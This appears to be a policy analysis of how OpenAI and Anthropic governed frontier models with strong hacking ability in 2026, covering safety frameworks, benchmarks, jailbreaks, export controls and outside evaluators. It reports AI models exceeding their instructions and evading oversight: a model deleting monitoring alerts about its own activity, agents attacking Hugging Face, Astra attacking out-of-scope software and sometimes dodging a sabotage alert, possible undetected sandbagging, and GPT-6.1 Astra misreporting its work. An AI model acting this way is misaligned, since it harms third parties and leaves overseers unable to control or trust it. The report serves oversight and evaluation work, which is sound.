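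This division could make OpenAI's more specific promises harder to enforce in California. When it announced the legal document, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including for practices that go beyond the law. If a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex arose now, OpenAI could argue that the misalignment requirement was part of the voluntary Preparedness Framework, not the document that SB 53 requires it to follow. A court might reject that argument because OpenAI says the two documents together describe its practices. Even so, companies have a clear incentive to keep the legal document vague and make their precise promises elsewhere.

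OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework usefully commits the company to reviewing the framework at least once a year and publishing material changes, with reasons, within 30 days. OpenAI also says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. This is better than waiting for proof, particularly when tests tend to understate what a model can do.

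### Can companies loosen their own rules?

A company that writes its own threshold can also raise it, or lower the safeguards it requires. The Preparedness Framework explicitly allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts, conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and acknowledge the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's and share information to prove this.

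These conditions provide some protection, but being more protective than a competitor is a weak standard when the competitor has almost no safeguards. In government tests, the safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not stop the model from attempting exploits or attacks. If OpenAI decided that such a model had reached OpenAI's High level, it could lower its own requirements substantially and still be more protective than Moonshot. The remaining check would be OpenAI's own judgement that lowering them added little risk.

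Competitors' models can also influence OpenAI less openly. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk other companies' models already pose. The four conditions for relaxing safeguards do not apply to that comparison. OpenAI has made a general promise to explain its decisions, and a full explanation might show how much the comparison mattered, but a short summary might not.

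A reasonable argument for some flexibility is that if attackers can already download an equally capable model, strict limits on OpenAI's model may inconvenience defenders without stopping many attacks. But the argument becomes weaker if every company uses it, because each could cite the last release as a reason to relax its own safeguards. The total risk would then rise even though each company judged its own contribution to be small. OpenAI acknowledges this danger and says its conditions are meant to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety".

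Companies also need to revise their frameworks because threats change. The Forum points out that a capability that is advanced today may later become ordinary defensive practice, so a permanent threshold could restrict useful tools for little benefit. Revision can also make the rules stricter, as it did when Google DeepMind added its intermediate levels and raised its security standard. Readers need the old text, the new text and the reason for the change to judge whether a revision has weakened a framework.

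OpenAI became stricter in some respects after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the incident and the early evidence about Astra made better monitoring and containment more urgent. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in late September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Each document should ideally become a safety case, a full argument with evidence that the risk is acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this an aspiration and was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

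OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November a model needed one safety review before it could move from research to internal use and another before external release. The first review covers internal use, which rules that apply only at public launch miss. OpenAI also pointed to its decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra as evidence that its standards can delay a product. That decision is stronger evidence than a written promise.

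The company has responded more broadly by proposing common rules. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* describes a post by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman. They want developers to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of shared capability thresholds, which they argue would keep cautious companies from losing ground to careless ones. They suggest measuring capability with perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations.

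Shared thresholds would make it harder for one company to loosen its rules alone. But perplexity alone would be a poor trigger for cyber safeguards, because two models that predict text equally well could differ greatly in hacking skill. Computing power has the same weakness. Someone outside the companies would also need to check whether a model had reached a threshold and whether its safeguards were adequate.

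### Outside checks on the companies' claims

Independent critics have focused on how little the frameworks commit companies to do. The assessment described earlier gave most of the twelve frameworks low scores. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found OpenAI's 2025 version clearly better than its predecessor, but objected that the sections on safeguards did not specify how confident the company had to be that the safeguards worked. Without a required level of confidence, two reviewers could accept very different evidence and both claim to have followed the framework.

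The same critic considered cyber misuse relatively low-stakes when a company runs the model on its own servers, because people would probably notice small attacks first and the company could withdraw the model. This argument is weaker for a model that can automate many attacks at once, since the damage might spread before anyone identified the cause. It does not apply to open weights, which the developer cannot recall.

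On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the assessors can use some of the internal resources that OpenAI's researchers have, including model checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff. Apollo's team of six will work inside the company for four months and publish two reports. The team will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, whether they have tried to during internal use, and whether OpenAI would detect an attempt.

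OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how this limits its findings. These terms should let readers see where the evidence is incomplete.

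The arrangement still falls short of Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic's offer to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, because OpenAI chose which resources to provide for each assessment. The first assessments also cover alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, not how well a model can hack. They may show whether a model with dangerous skills would misuse them on its own initiative, but they will not test whether OpenAI assigned that model the right cyber level.

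## Anthropic's releases from Claude Mythos Preview onward

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to offer Claude Mythos Preview to the public, largely because of the model's hacking ability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states in a footnote that the decision did not stem from the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's main safety policy. The card's summary of catastrophic risks under that policy covers chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, but not cyberattacks. Two months later Anthropic released a similar model to the public with strict safeguards, and within three days a US government order led the company to withdraw it.

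### The tests Anthropic published

Anthropic gave its staff access to an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, after a 24-hour review meant to ensure that the model would not damage internal systems. It announced the model and published the system card six weeks later, on 7 April. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Whether the card met California's SB 53 deadline for a transparency report may therefore depend on whether the partners' early work counted as evaluation.

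Anthropic's researchers published further results in two technical posts. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026), published on the day of the announcement, described their tests. In May, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas et al., 2026) added scores on two new academic benchmarks. The table compares Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous frontier model.

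| Test | Task | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Reproduce 1,507 known flaws in open-source software from short descriptions | 83% | 67% |
| Firefox 147 | Turn known crashes in the browser's JavaScript engine into working exploits | 181 exploits | 2 exploits in several hundred attempts |
| OSS-Fuzz | Crash open-source programs through about 7,000 entry points, as severely as possible | Full control of 10 targets | No full control |
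| ExploitBench | Write exploits for 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | Ran any code it chose in 21 cases | None |
| ExploitGym | Exploit 898 known flaws, with two hours for each | 157 | 15 |

Opus 4.6 could already reproduce most known flaws but could rarely turn them into attacks. Mythos Preview improved much more at writing exploits than at finding flaws.

The Firefox result is less impressive than the number of successful exploits makes it look. The model received 50 groups of crashes and had five attempts at each, but it could choose which bug to exploit, and almost every success relied on the same two bugs. When Anthropic removed those two, Mythos Preview still outperformed the older models. It exploited four different bugs in all, while Opus 4.6 exploited one, unreliably. The test also left out the browser's sandbox, which separates web pages from the rest of the computer.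 An attacker would also need to get through the sandbox to take over a real user's machine.

ExploitGym's main results also came from tests with security defences turned off. ExploitBench was more demanding in this respect, because the model had to break out of a sandbox inside the JavaScript engine. Anthropic ran the tests on its own models, and the researchers who created the benchmark, from Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, then verified the results and transcripts. This outside check makes the ExploitBench score better evidence than Anthropic's internal results. But the figure of 21 combines two versions of the test with three attempts each, so the model had up to six chances at each flaw.

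Cheng and colleagues also tested whether models could steal money from smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. In simulations of 12 real attacks, Mythos Preview took $35 million, about 75% more than the next-best model. Much of the difference was because only Mythos Preview exploited every contract. The dollar total depends heavily on how much money the largest contracts held, so it is a poor measure of general skill.

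The system card gives the number of attempts for its cyber tests but not the token limits. It also reports findings from unnamed outside testers. One finding, that Mythos Preview had completed a simulated attack on a corporate network, resembles the result UK AISI published in more detail that month. The testers also reported that the model failed to find a new way out of a correctly configured sandbox with up-to-date patches.

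### The search for unknown flaws

Known flaws may appear in a model's training data, so Carlini and colleagues also had Mythos Preview search for new ones. They put a program and its source code in an isolated environment and asked the model to find a vulnerability. Many copies worked in parallel on different files, starting with those the model rated most likely to contain serious bugs. Another copy then checked whether each reported flaw was real and important.

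The researchers reported finding flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. When OpenBSD received a message confirming which data had arrived, it did not check where the confirmed range began. An attacker could choose a starting number so far out of range that the computer's arithmetic overflowed and the number appeared both too low and too high. The system would then delete the only entry in a list, try to attach a new entry to it, and crash.

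The run that found this bug cost less than $50, but the researchers could not have known in advance which run would succeed. The whole search took a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000. It also produced several dozen less serious findings, so the average cost per finding was probably a few hundred dollars, which many criminal groups could afford.

Carlini and colleagues wrote that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and found a working one the next morning. This suggests considerable uplift, but it is an anecdote with no comparison group, so it cannot replace an uplift study.

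Anthropic withheld the details of most flaws because maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of them. Outsiders therefore could not verify much of the company's largest claim, that the model had found thousands of high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities.

Anthropic hired security contractors to check 198 of the reports. The contractors' severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. This is good evidence about those 198 reports but weaker evidence about the thousands of others, which may differ because Anthropic sends the most serious-looking bugs for human review first.

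For some undisclosed flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a document about the flaw. Even a small change to the document would produce a different code. Anthropic promised to release each document once its disclosure process was complete, at most 135 days after reporting the flaw to those responsible for the software. Readers could then confirm that Anthropic had the document in April, but they would still have to judge whether the flaw was serious.

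The software's maintainers are better placed to check whether reported bugs are real. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), from Firefox's developer Mozilla, lists individual bugs by number. One involved a web table with more than 65,535 rows, which overflowed a counter. Fuzzers, tools that bombard a program with automatically generated input, had missed it for years. Mozilla cautioned that many of the bugs would help an attacker only in combination with another flaw. Mozilla was not a detached observer, since it had worked with Anthropic on earlier Firefox bugs.

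### Restricted access and the government's response

Anthropic named eleven launch partners besides itself for Project Glasswing, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to Mythos Preview. They could use it only for cybersecurity, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits.

Anthropic used classifiers to monitor its partners' use of Mythos Preview but did not block their requests, so protection depended mainly on choosing trustworthy partners and noticing misuse quickly. It sorted suspicious activity into prohibited uses such as building computer worms, high-risk uses such as writing exploits, and ordinary security work that could also cause harm. For future public models, it planned to block the prohibited uses and most of the high-risk ones.

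The purpose was to give defenders a head start. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, thought open-weight models might catch up at finding bugs in only about six months, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. About three months later, Moonshot's Kimi K3 still failed to gain full control in any ExploitBench task, but those tasks require exploiting bugs, which is harder than finding them.

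Anthropic told Platformer that it had briefed senior US officials before the launch, including staff at CISA and CAISI, and had offered to help the government evaluate the model. Platformer, whose writer disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, said it was unclear whether the government was accepting the offer. Fortune (2026) cited an Axios report that Anthropic had privately warned top officials about the danger of large-scale cyberattacks. The system card states that government organisations had tested the model for cyber and other risks, but it does not name them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether US officials received more detailed results than the public.

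President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic said in a June post, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), that it had worked with the government for ten weeks as officials developed the approach in that order. By that account, the work began in late April, about two weeks after the announcement.

The order's content also suggests that Mythos Preview influenced it. The order's model test covers only cyber capabilities, and the order provides for government access before a developer gives a model to trusted partners. Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to such partners. The timing and the resemblance are circumstantial evidence, and officials may have had other reasons too. Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* attributed Washington's closer oversight of new models to concern about misuse by military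 intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released the same model as two products. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Claude Fable 5 was available to the public, with classifiers that redirected many cybersecurity requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

Anthropic described Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. It said Fable 5 offered no unique offensive abilities. Because the two products shared a model, this difference came entirely from the safeguards. A capability test of Mythos 5 would therefore show what an attacker could gain by bypassing Fable 5's safeguards.

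Anthropic doubled the number of staff working on these protections in the month before the launch. It deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. With this safety margin, a user who got slightly past the classifiers would usually reach only low-risk material. As a result, Fable 5 also refused legitimate work from programmers and security staff.

### The suspension

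On Friday 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that the company now needed US permission before any foreign national could use either model, wherever they were. The rule also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it disabled both models for everyone.

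The Congressional Research Service was almost certainly referring to this episode when it wrote on 9 July that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. It did not name the model, but the date and description fit. The law firm Greenberg Traurig wrote in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that it knew of no earlier case in which the US had used export controls against a particular frontier model. The government ordered a suspension only for foreign nationals, but Anthropic extended it to Americans because it could not separate the two groups.

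The government acted under its national security export powers, not the executive order Trump had signed ten days earlier. Export controls can apply inside the United States because American rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national there as a "deemed export". Ghaffary and Eastland reported that the move raised legal questions about whether export controls can regulate access to AI models at all. One difficulty is that customers never obtain the model itself, only its answers to the requests they send to the company's computers.

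The letter gave no specific details of the government's concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) identified Amazon as the source. Amazon's cloud business was one of Glasswing's launch partners.

Amazon's researchers had used prompts that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit a flaw. According to Gold, the government considered this prompting a way to give Fable 5 Mythos-level capabilities. Anthropic replied that less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the exploit, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

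If those comparisons are right, Amazon's examples did not give attackers anything new. The comparisons are weaker evidence that the jailbreak itself was harmless, because someone could have used the same technique on harder flaws that only a Mythos-class model could exploit. Anthropic said the technique had not exposed any such ability, but its post gives no results from harder targets. The post also does not include Amazon's prompts or identify the vulnerabilities, so outsiders could not repeat the comparisons from the post alone.

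### How access returned

On 26 June the government allowed selected US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic made Fable 5 available again the next day.

The main technical change was a new classifier, which Anthropic trained while working closely with the government. Anthropic said the classifier blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases and that anything that still got through would not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The second claim matters because attackers can try repeatedly. If 1% of independent attempts succeeded, an attacker who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. The 99% figure covers only the technique Amazon had reported.

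CAISI reviewed the safeguards before the government lifted the controls, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*. Anthropic said CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and new versions and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI did not publish its methods or results, which makes the endorsement less useful. The administration had told it that month to stop publishing its model assessments. If CAISI did consider the old safeguards extraordinarily strong, the case for suspending the model looks weaker.

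In his letter lifting the controls, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and work with officials on standards and releases for future models. Anthropic said it would expand government evaluators' early access to models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security, so that they could test both the models and their safeguards before broad release. It also promised to provide the evaluators with staff and computing power, and to tell the government about significant jailbreaks.

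These commitments go further than the executive order, which requires nothing from developers. But Anthropic did not specify a minimum testing period or who decides whether a model advances the frontier. It also did not promise to wait for approval, though after June it had good reason to expect trouble if it ignored an official objection.

The company also began drafting a common way to rate jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft has four criteria:

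- how much capability the jailbreak adds beyond existing tools
- how many different offensive tasks it works for
- how little effort an attacker needs to turn it into an attack
- how easily someone could discover or obtain it.

A shared scale could have helped in June, when the government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the same report was. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion, because weaker models could do the same work. But this criterion has the same weakness as Amazon's capability threshold, because a jailbreak of a given power will score lower as open-weight models improve.

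### Cyber reporting on later models

In September Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Their system card says they have the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any models the company had released, with results that matched or exceeded those of Mythos 5. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Claude Opus 5 on almost all the cyber tests in the card, including ExploitBench, ExploitGym, OSS-Fuzz and the Firefox test. Results on those four tests can be compared with Mythos Preview's if the number of attempts and the other conditions stayed the same.

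The card also rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low. Anthropic said the change reflected greater uncertainty after its models misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations.

In October Anthropic replaced the division between Glasswing partners and everyone else with three levels of access for security professionals. Each level includes Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos 5.1, with classifiers that block less than those on the public versions. Two customers using Opus 5.5 could therefore get quite different help with an exploit. Existing Glasswing members move to a level called Specialized Access.

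Outsiders can check some of this. ExploitBench and ExploitGym come from academic groups, and Anthropic has published the code and data for its smart-contract test. But running these tests on Mythos 5.1 requires access to the model, which neither ENISA nor, reportedly, UK AISI had in September.

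## OpenAI's releases from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI based its cyber decisions in 2026 on levels it had written into its Preparedness Framework the year before, whereas Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview for reasons outside its main safety policy. OpenAI first treated a model as High in February and designated one as Critical in September. These levels shaped what OpenAI tested, what it told the public and which users got the strongest functions, but they gave much less guidance on how good the safeguards on a Critical model had to be.

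### GPT-5.3-Codex and the precautionary label

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. The company had already said it was planning as though each new model could reach the High level. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the model's High label as a precaution, because the company had no definitive evidence that the model had crossed the threshold but could not rule it out.

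OpenAI had studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and concluded that they all required three skills: finding advanced exploits, running an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid discovery. It chose a test for each skill and set pass marks. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three tests.

GPT-5.3-Codex did no better than its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on professional-level capture-the-flag tasks. On CVE-Bench, which involves finding and exploiting flaws in real web applications, it scored 90%, compared with 87% for GPT-5.2-Codex. It improved most on OpenAI's cyber range, completing 12 of 15 scenarios, up from eight.

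OpenAI used CVE-Bench to measure consistency, whose absence had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High. But OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the difference between 87% and 90% is about three runs out of 102, which could easily be due to chance. The range result is better evidence, although a model passed a scenario if it succeeded even once in 16 trials. A model with a 5% chance of success per trial would pass more than half the time.

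The model failed a scenario that required it to avoid setting off alarms. In early attempts, it found a key in a log file, used the key to enter the monitoring system and deleted the alerts about its activity. OpenAI had not intended this route, and once OpenAI closed it, the model could no longer complete the scenario.

Outside tests by the security firm Irregular gave weaker support for a High label. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 86% of runs on simulated network attacks, 72% on finding and exploiting flaws, and 53% on evading detection. GPT-5.2 Thinking, an older general-purpose model, did at least as well in all three categories, though Irregular used a different scaffold for it. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of long, multi-stage operations.

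OpenAI considered passing its three tests necessary but not sufficient for the High level, so it could have decided that the model fell short. Caution was the better choice because the safeguards had little effect on most customers. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, classifiers sent suspicious requests to the less capable GPT-5.2. Logged-in users could still use the model's full cyber abilities by default, but those who often used the riskier functions had to verify their identity.

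The label did carry a legal risk. The Midas Project's complaint under California's SB 53 relied on OpenAI's decision to treat the model as High. OpenAI would have avoided that complaint if it had waited for proof before applying the label. This gives companies an unfortunate reason to be less cautious.

### Four weeks from warning to release

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, which it had not yet released. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had reached this conclusion the night before, from tests run over the previous few days. None of the laws described earlier required such an early public warning.

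OpenAI paused only the internal work with Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements. The requirements included isolated test environments, tighter limits on network access and tools, and encryption of the model's weights. Automated monitors also read the model's written reasoning and alerted security staff to risky behaviour.

OpenAI had separately paused some of its most advanced training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. It then resumed smaller-scale work under stricter controls but held back some larger training runs for future versions of Astra. It restarted the largest of these on 28 August. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold when OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on 1 September.

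The company began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later. The general version handled defensive tasks such as secure code review but blocked exploit writing, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. OpenAI limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers and planned to extend it to vetted defenders through an access level called Daybreak Blue.

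OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows that Astra's help with cyber requests depends heavily on the user's access level. Astra completed 2.4% of requests for a proof-of-concept exploit (a demonstration that a flaw is real) with ordinary access and 92% with Daybreak Blue access. For simulated attacks of the kind security teams run against their own organisations, the rate rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. In a separate test of advanced cyber tasks, however, even Daybreak Blue users got full help with only 3.5% of requests.

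OpenAI warned that the safeguards might also interrupt work unrelated to hacking, especially long tasks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). A user of ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, might be able to review the flagged action and continue, but a task sent through the company's programming interface would stop.

### The evidence for the Critical level

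By September OpenAI had retired CVE-Bench and its capture-the-flag tests, two of the three tests behind the High label seven months earlier, because they had become too easy. It replaced them with harder benchmarks and long trials supervised by experts.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, the test built on known Chrome flaws. OpenAI featured this score prominently in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, but warned in the system card that the model might have learned about the flaws during training. In one task, Astra could not exploit the flaw it had been given, so it recalled and used a different published flaw.

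OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra ran code of its choice in 31.5% of attempts on this version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). It also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

ExploitBench gives full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts succeeds, while the 31.5% figure counts every attempt. The fall from 100% to 31.5% therefore does not mean that memorised answers explain most of the first score. If each attempt had an independent 31.5% chance of success, at least one of five would succeed on about 85% of flaws. The true share would probably be lower, because successes tend to cluster on the easier flaws.

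The table compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous OpenAI model, on four other tests.

| Test | Who ran it | Task | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | OpenAI | Work out how 262 compiled programs function, with four tries at each | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Sandbox Bench | OpenAI | Exploit software like that used in OpenAI's own systems | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber | Irregular | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
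| CyScenarioBench | Irregular | Carry out long, multi-stage operations | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Astra also scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, according to Android Central. The score is not comparable with Mythos Preview's, because Anthropic limited the time for each flaw, while OpenAI limited tokens but not time.

The expert-supervised trials are most relevant to the Critical level, which requires a model to develop zero-day exploits in many hardened systems without human help. OpenAI gave Astra a goal, the target's source code and standard research tools, and let it run up to 64 subagents at once. The experts could check its work and keep it safe, but could not suggest ideas or steer the research.

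Astra took 29 hours to develop a working attack that escaped the sandbox of a widely used browser, but the experts then found that the test version lacked some of the public version's protections. OpenAI asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Within 12 hours, Astra also found several previously unknown flaws in an operating system and developed a way for an ordinary user to gain full control.

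These results are strong evidence that Astra could, almost unaided, turn unknown flaws into working attacks on well-protected software. They are weaker evidence that it could do so in "many" such systems, because OpenAI described a browser and an operating system but did not disclose how many other targets the experts had tried or how many trials had failed.

Irregular's findings make the case for rating Astra Critical less clear. Astra found serious, previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and a cloud database, but it never succeeded against a fully hardened target and solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Irregular may define "hardened" more strictly than OpenAI, or OpenAI may have given the model more time and computing power. OpenAI still had reason to choose the higher level, because treating a Critical model as High would be more dangerous than treating a High model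 as Critical.

A model can also reach the Critical level by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack from start to finish. There is less published evidence that Astra can do this, because OpenAI's own tests in the card focus on flaws and exploits. The main evidence is Astra's average success rate of 59% on CyScenarioBench. The designation therefore seems to rest mostly on Astra's ability to develop exploits.

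### Who else tested Astra, and what OpenAI left out

In August OpenAI had promised to test Astra's capabilities with "relevant government agencies and select AI safety organizations". Irregular is the only outside evaluator named in the system card's section on cyber capability. A US agency may have tested the model in secret, as the June executive order allows, but readers cannot tell from that section whether one did.

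UK AISI's results in the card cover Astra's behaviour and how easily people could monitor it, not the limits of its hacking skill. Astra attacked software outside its assignment in 60 of 499 simulated runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions explicitly ruled out the internet. The first rate, about 12%, is well below the 29.2% in the institute's later report, perhaps because the test versions differed.

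Some outside testers had little time. Apollo Research had three days to look for deception and sabotage, while the EU code suggests 20 business days. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model either way, partly because testing was so short and Astra often recognised that it was in a test. UK AISI also reported that limited time had made its work on monitoring less thorough.

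Four private firms tried to break the safeguards and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's own teams, which could read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard rules, did find new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and the company added protections against them. The outside firms' failure is therefore reassuring about ordinary attackers, but it does not rule out a serious jailbreak.

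OpenAI withheld the names and detailed configurations of the products Astra broke into, and the methods it used, because the flaws might remain unpatched. It also published only a summary of its internal report on safeguards, leaving out details that could help attackers. These are good reasons, but they would not justify withholding the number of targets and failed trials.

The conditions of Irregular's tests are also harder to find out than in February. The GPT-5.3-Codex card gave the limit on the model's turns, its reasoning setting and how the scaffold handled long tasks. The section on Irregular's tests of Astra gives none of these, nor the dates of the tests. These details would have been more useful for Astra, the Critical model, than for GPT-5.3-Codex, whose label OpenAI applied as a precaution.

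OpenAI continued to revise the Astra card after launch. On 9 September it said more about the limitations of its alignment tests, adding that the absence of observed failures did not establish that the model was reliable. The correction was sensible, but people deciding whether to use Astra in its first week did not have it.

### Whether the release followed the framework

OpenAI had a duty to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards, and whether it complied depends partly on when that duty began. If the duty began with the designation on 1 September, OpenAI has a reasonable case that it complied, because it had already strengthened its controls by then and described the safeguards it considered necessary that same day.

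The case is weaker if the duty began on 7 August. OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule that level out, and the same approach would have meant treating Astra as Critical from August. OpenAI's halt was partial, because it paused work that broke its new rules and held back some large training runs but let other work on Astra continue. OpenAI could reply that stopping everything would have prevented it from testing the safeguards.

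OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" and that the framework therefore permitted the release. It said the safeguards had to cover both misuse by people and attacks the model starts on its own. Its Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation and its leadership made the decision, as the framework provides.

Astra refused 91.5% of a set of jailbreak prompts about hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI ran this test without the classifiers that protect the public version, so an attacker would face further obstacles. The model alone still gave unsafe help in about one case in 12. The framework set no minimum refusal rate, so there is no agreed standard for judging whether the safeguards were good enough.

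The system that monitors the model itself for misbehaviour also has gaps. It runs while the model works, so a harmful action can happen before it intervenes. For some API requests, it can send an alert but cannot automatically pause the conversation. In one of OpenAI's tests, staff instructed Astra to secretly sabotage company systems, and the model sometimes avoided triggering the alert that pages the security team.

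OpenAI also found that it probably could not reliably detect it if Astra secretly underperformed in tests. This matters more for AI self-improvement, where OpenAI judged the model to be below High, than for hacking. OpenAI could not have rated Astra's hacking ability too low, because it gave the model the highest rating, Critical.

OpenAI considered Astra better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack off-limits systems in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. Gooding's article for the security company Socket, *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, emphasised the scope violations and monitoring gaps that independent tests had revealed. Astra may well have improved on the older model and still been too prone to exceed its instructions. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol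 cannot show whether the remaining risk is acceptable, which is the more important question for a Critical model.

### The version OpenAI withheld

In late September OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Kobie (2026) reported in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* that the company had found the model did not reliably stay within the scope of its tasks. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the model also fell short in how it reported its work to users.

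The decision to stop this launch depended on the model's behaviour, not on a new cyber threshold. OpenAI had already released a Critical model, so a high level of hacking skill was no longer enough to stop a launch. A model that exceeds its instructions and then describes its work poorly is especially dangerous if it can also break into well-protected systems, because its user may not learn what it did.

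OpenAI's quoted explanation does not include a rate of violations or a comparison with GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than GPT-6 Astra or failed a stricter standard. If it was as bad as the older model, the decision would raise doubts about keeping the older model on the market.

The reporting rules do little to fill this gap. California's transparency report and the EU's Model Report are due only when a model reaches customers, so a developer that withholds a model for safety reasons may have to disclose less about it than about one it releases. State officials could still learn something from California's confidential summaries of internal use, but the public could not.

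### GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, with a smaller and cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. It published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) the same day. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had only recently resumed training its most capable systems after a brief pause, and had cut off their internet access.

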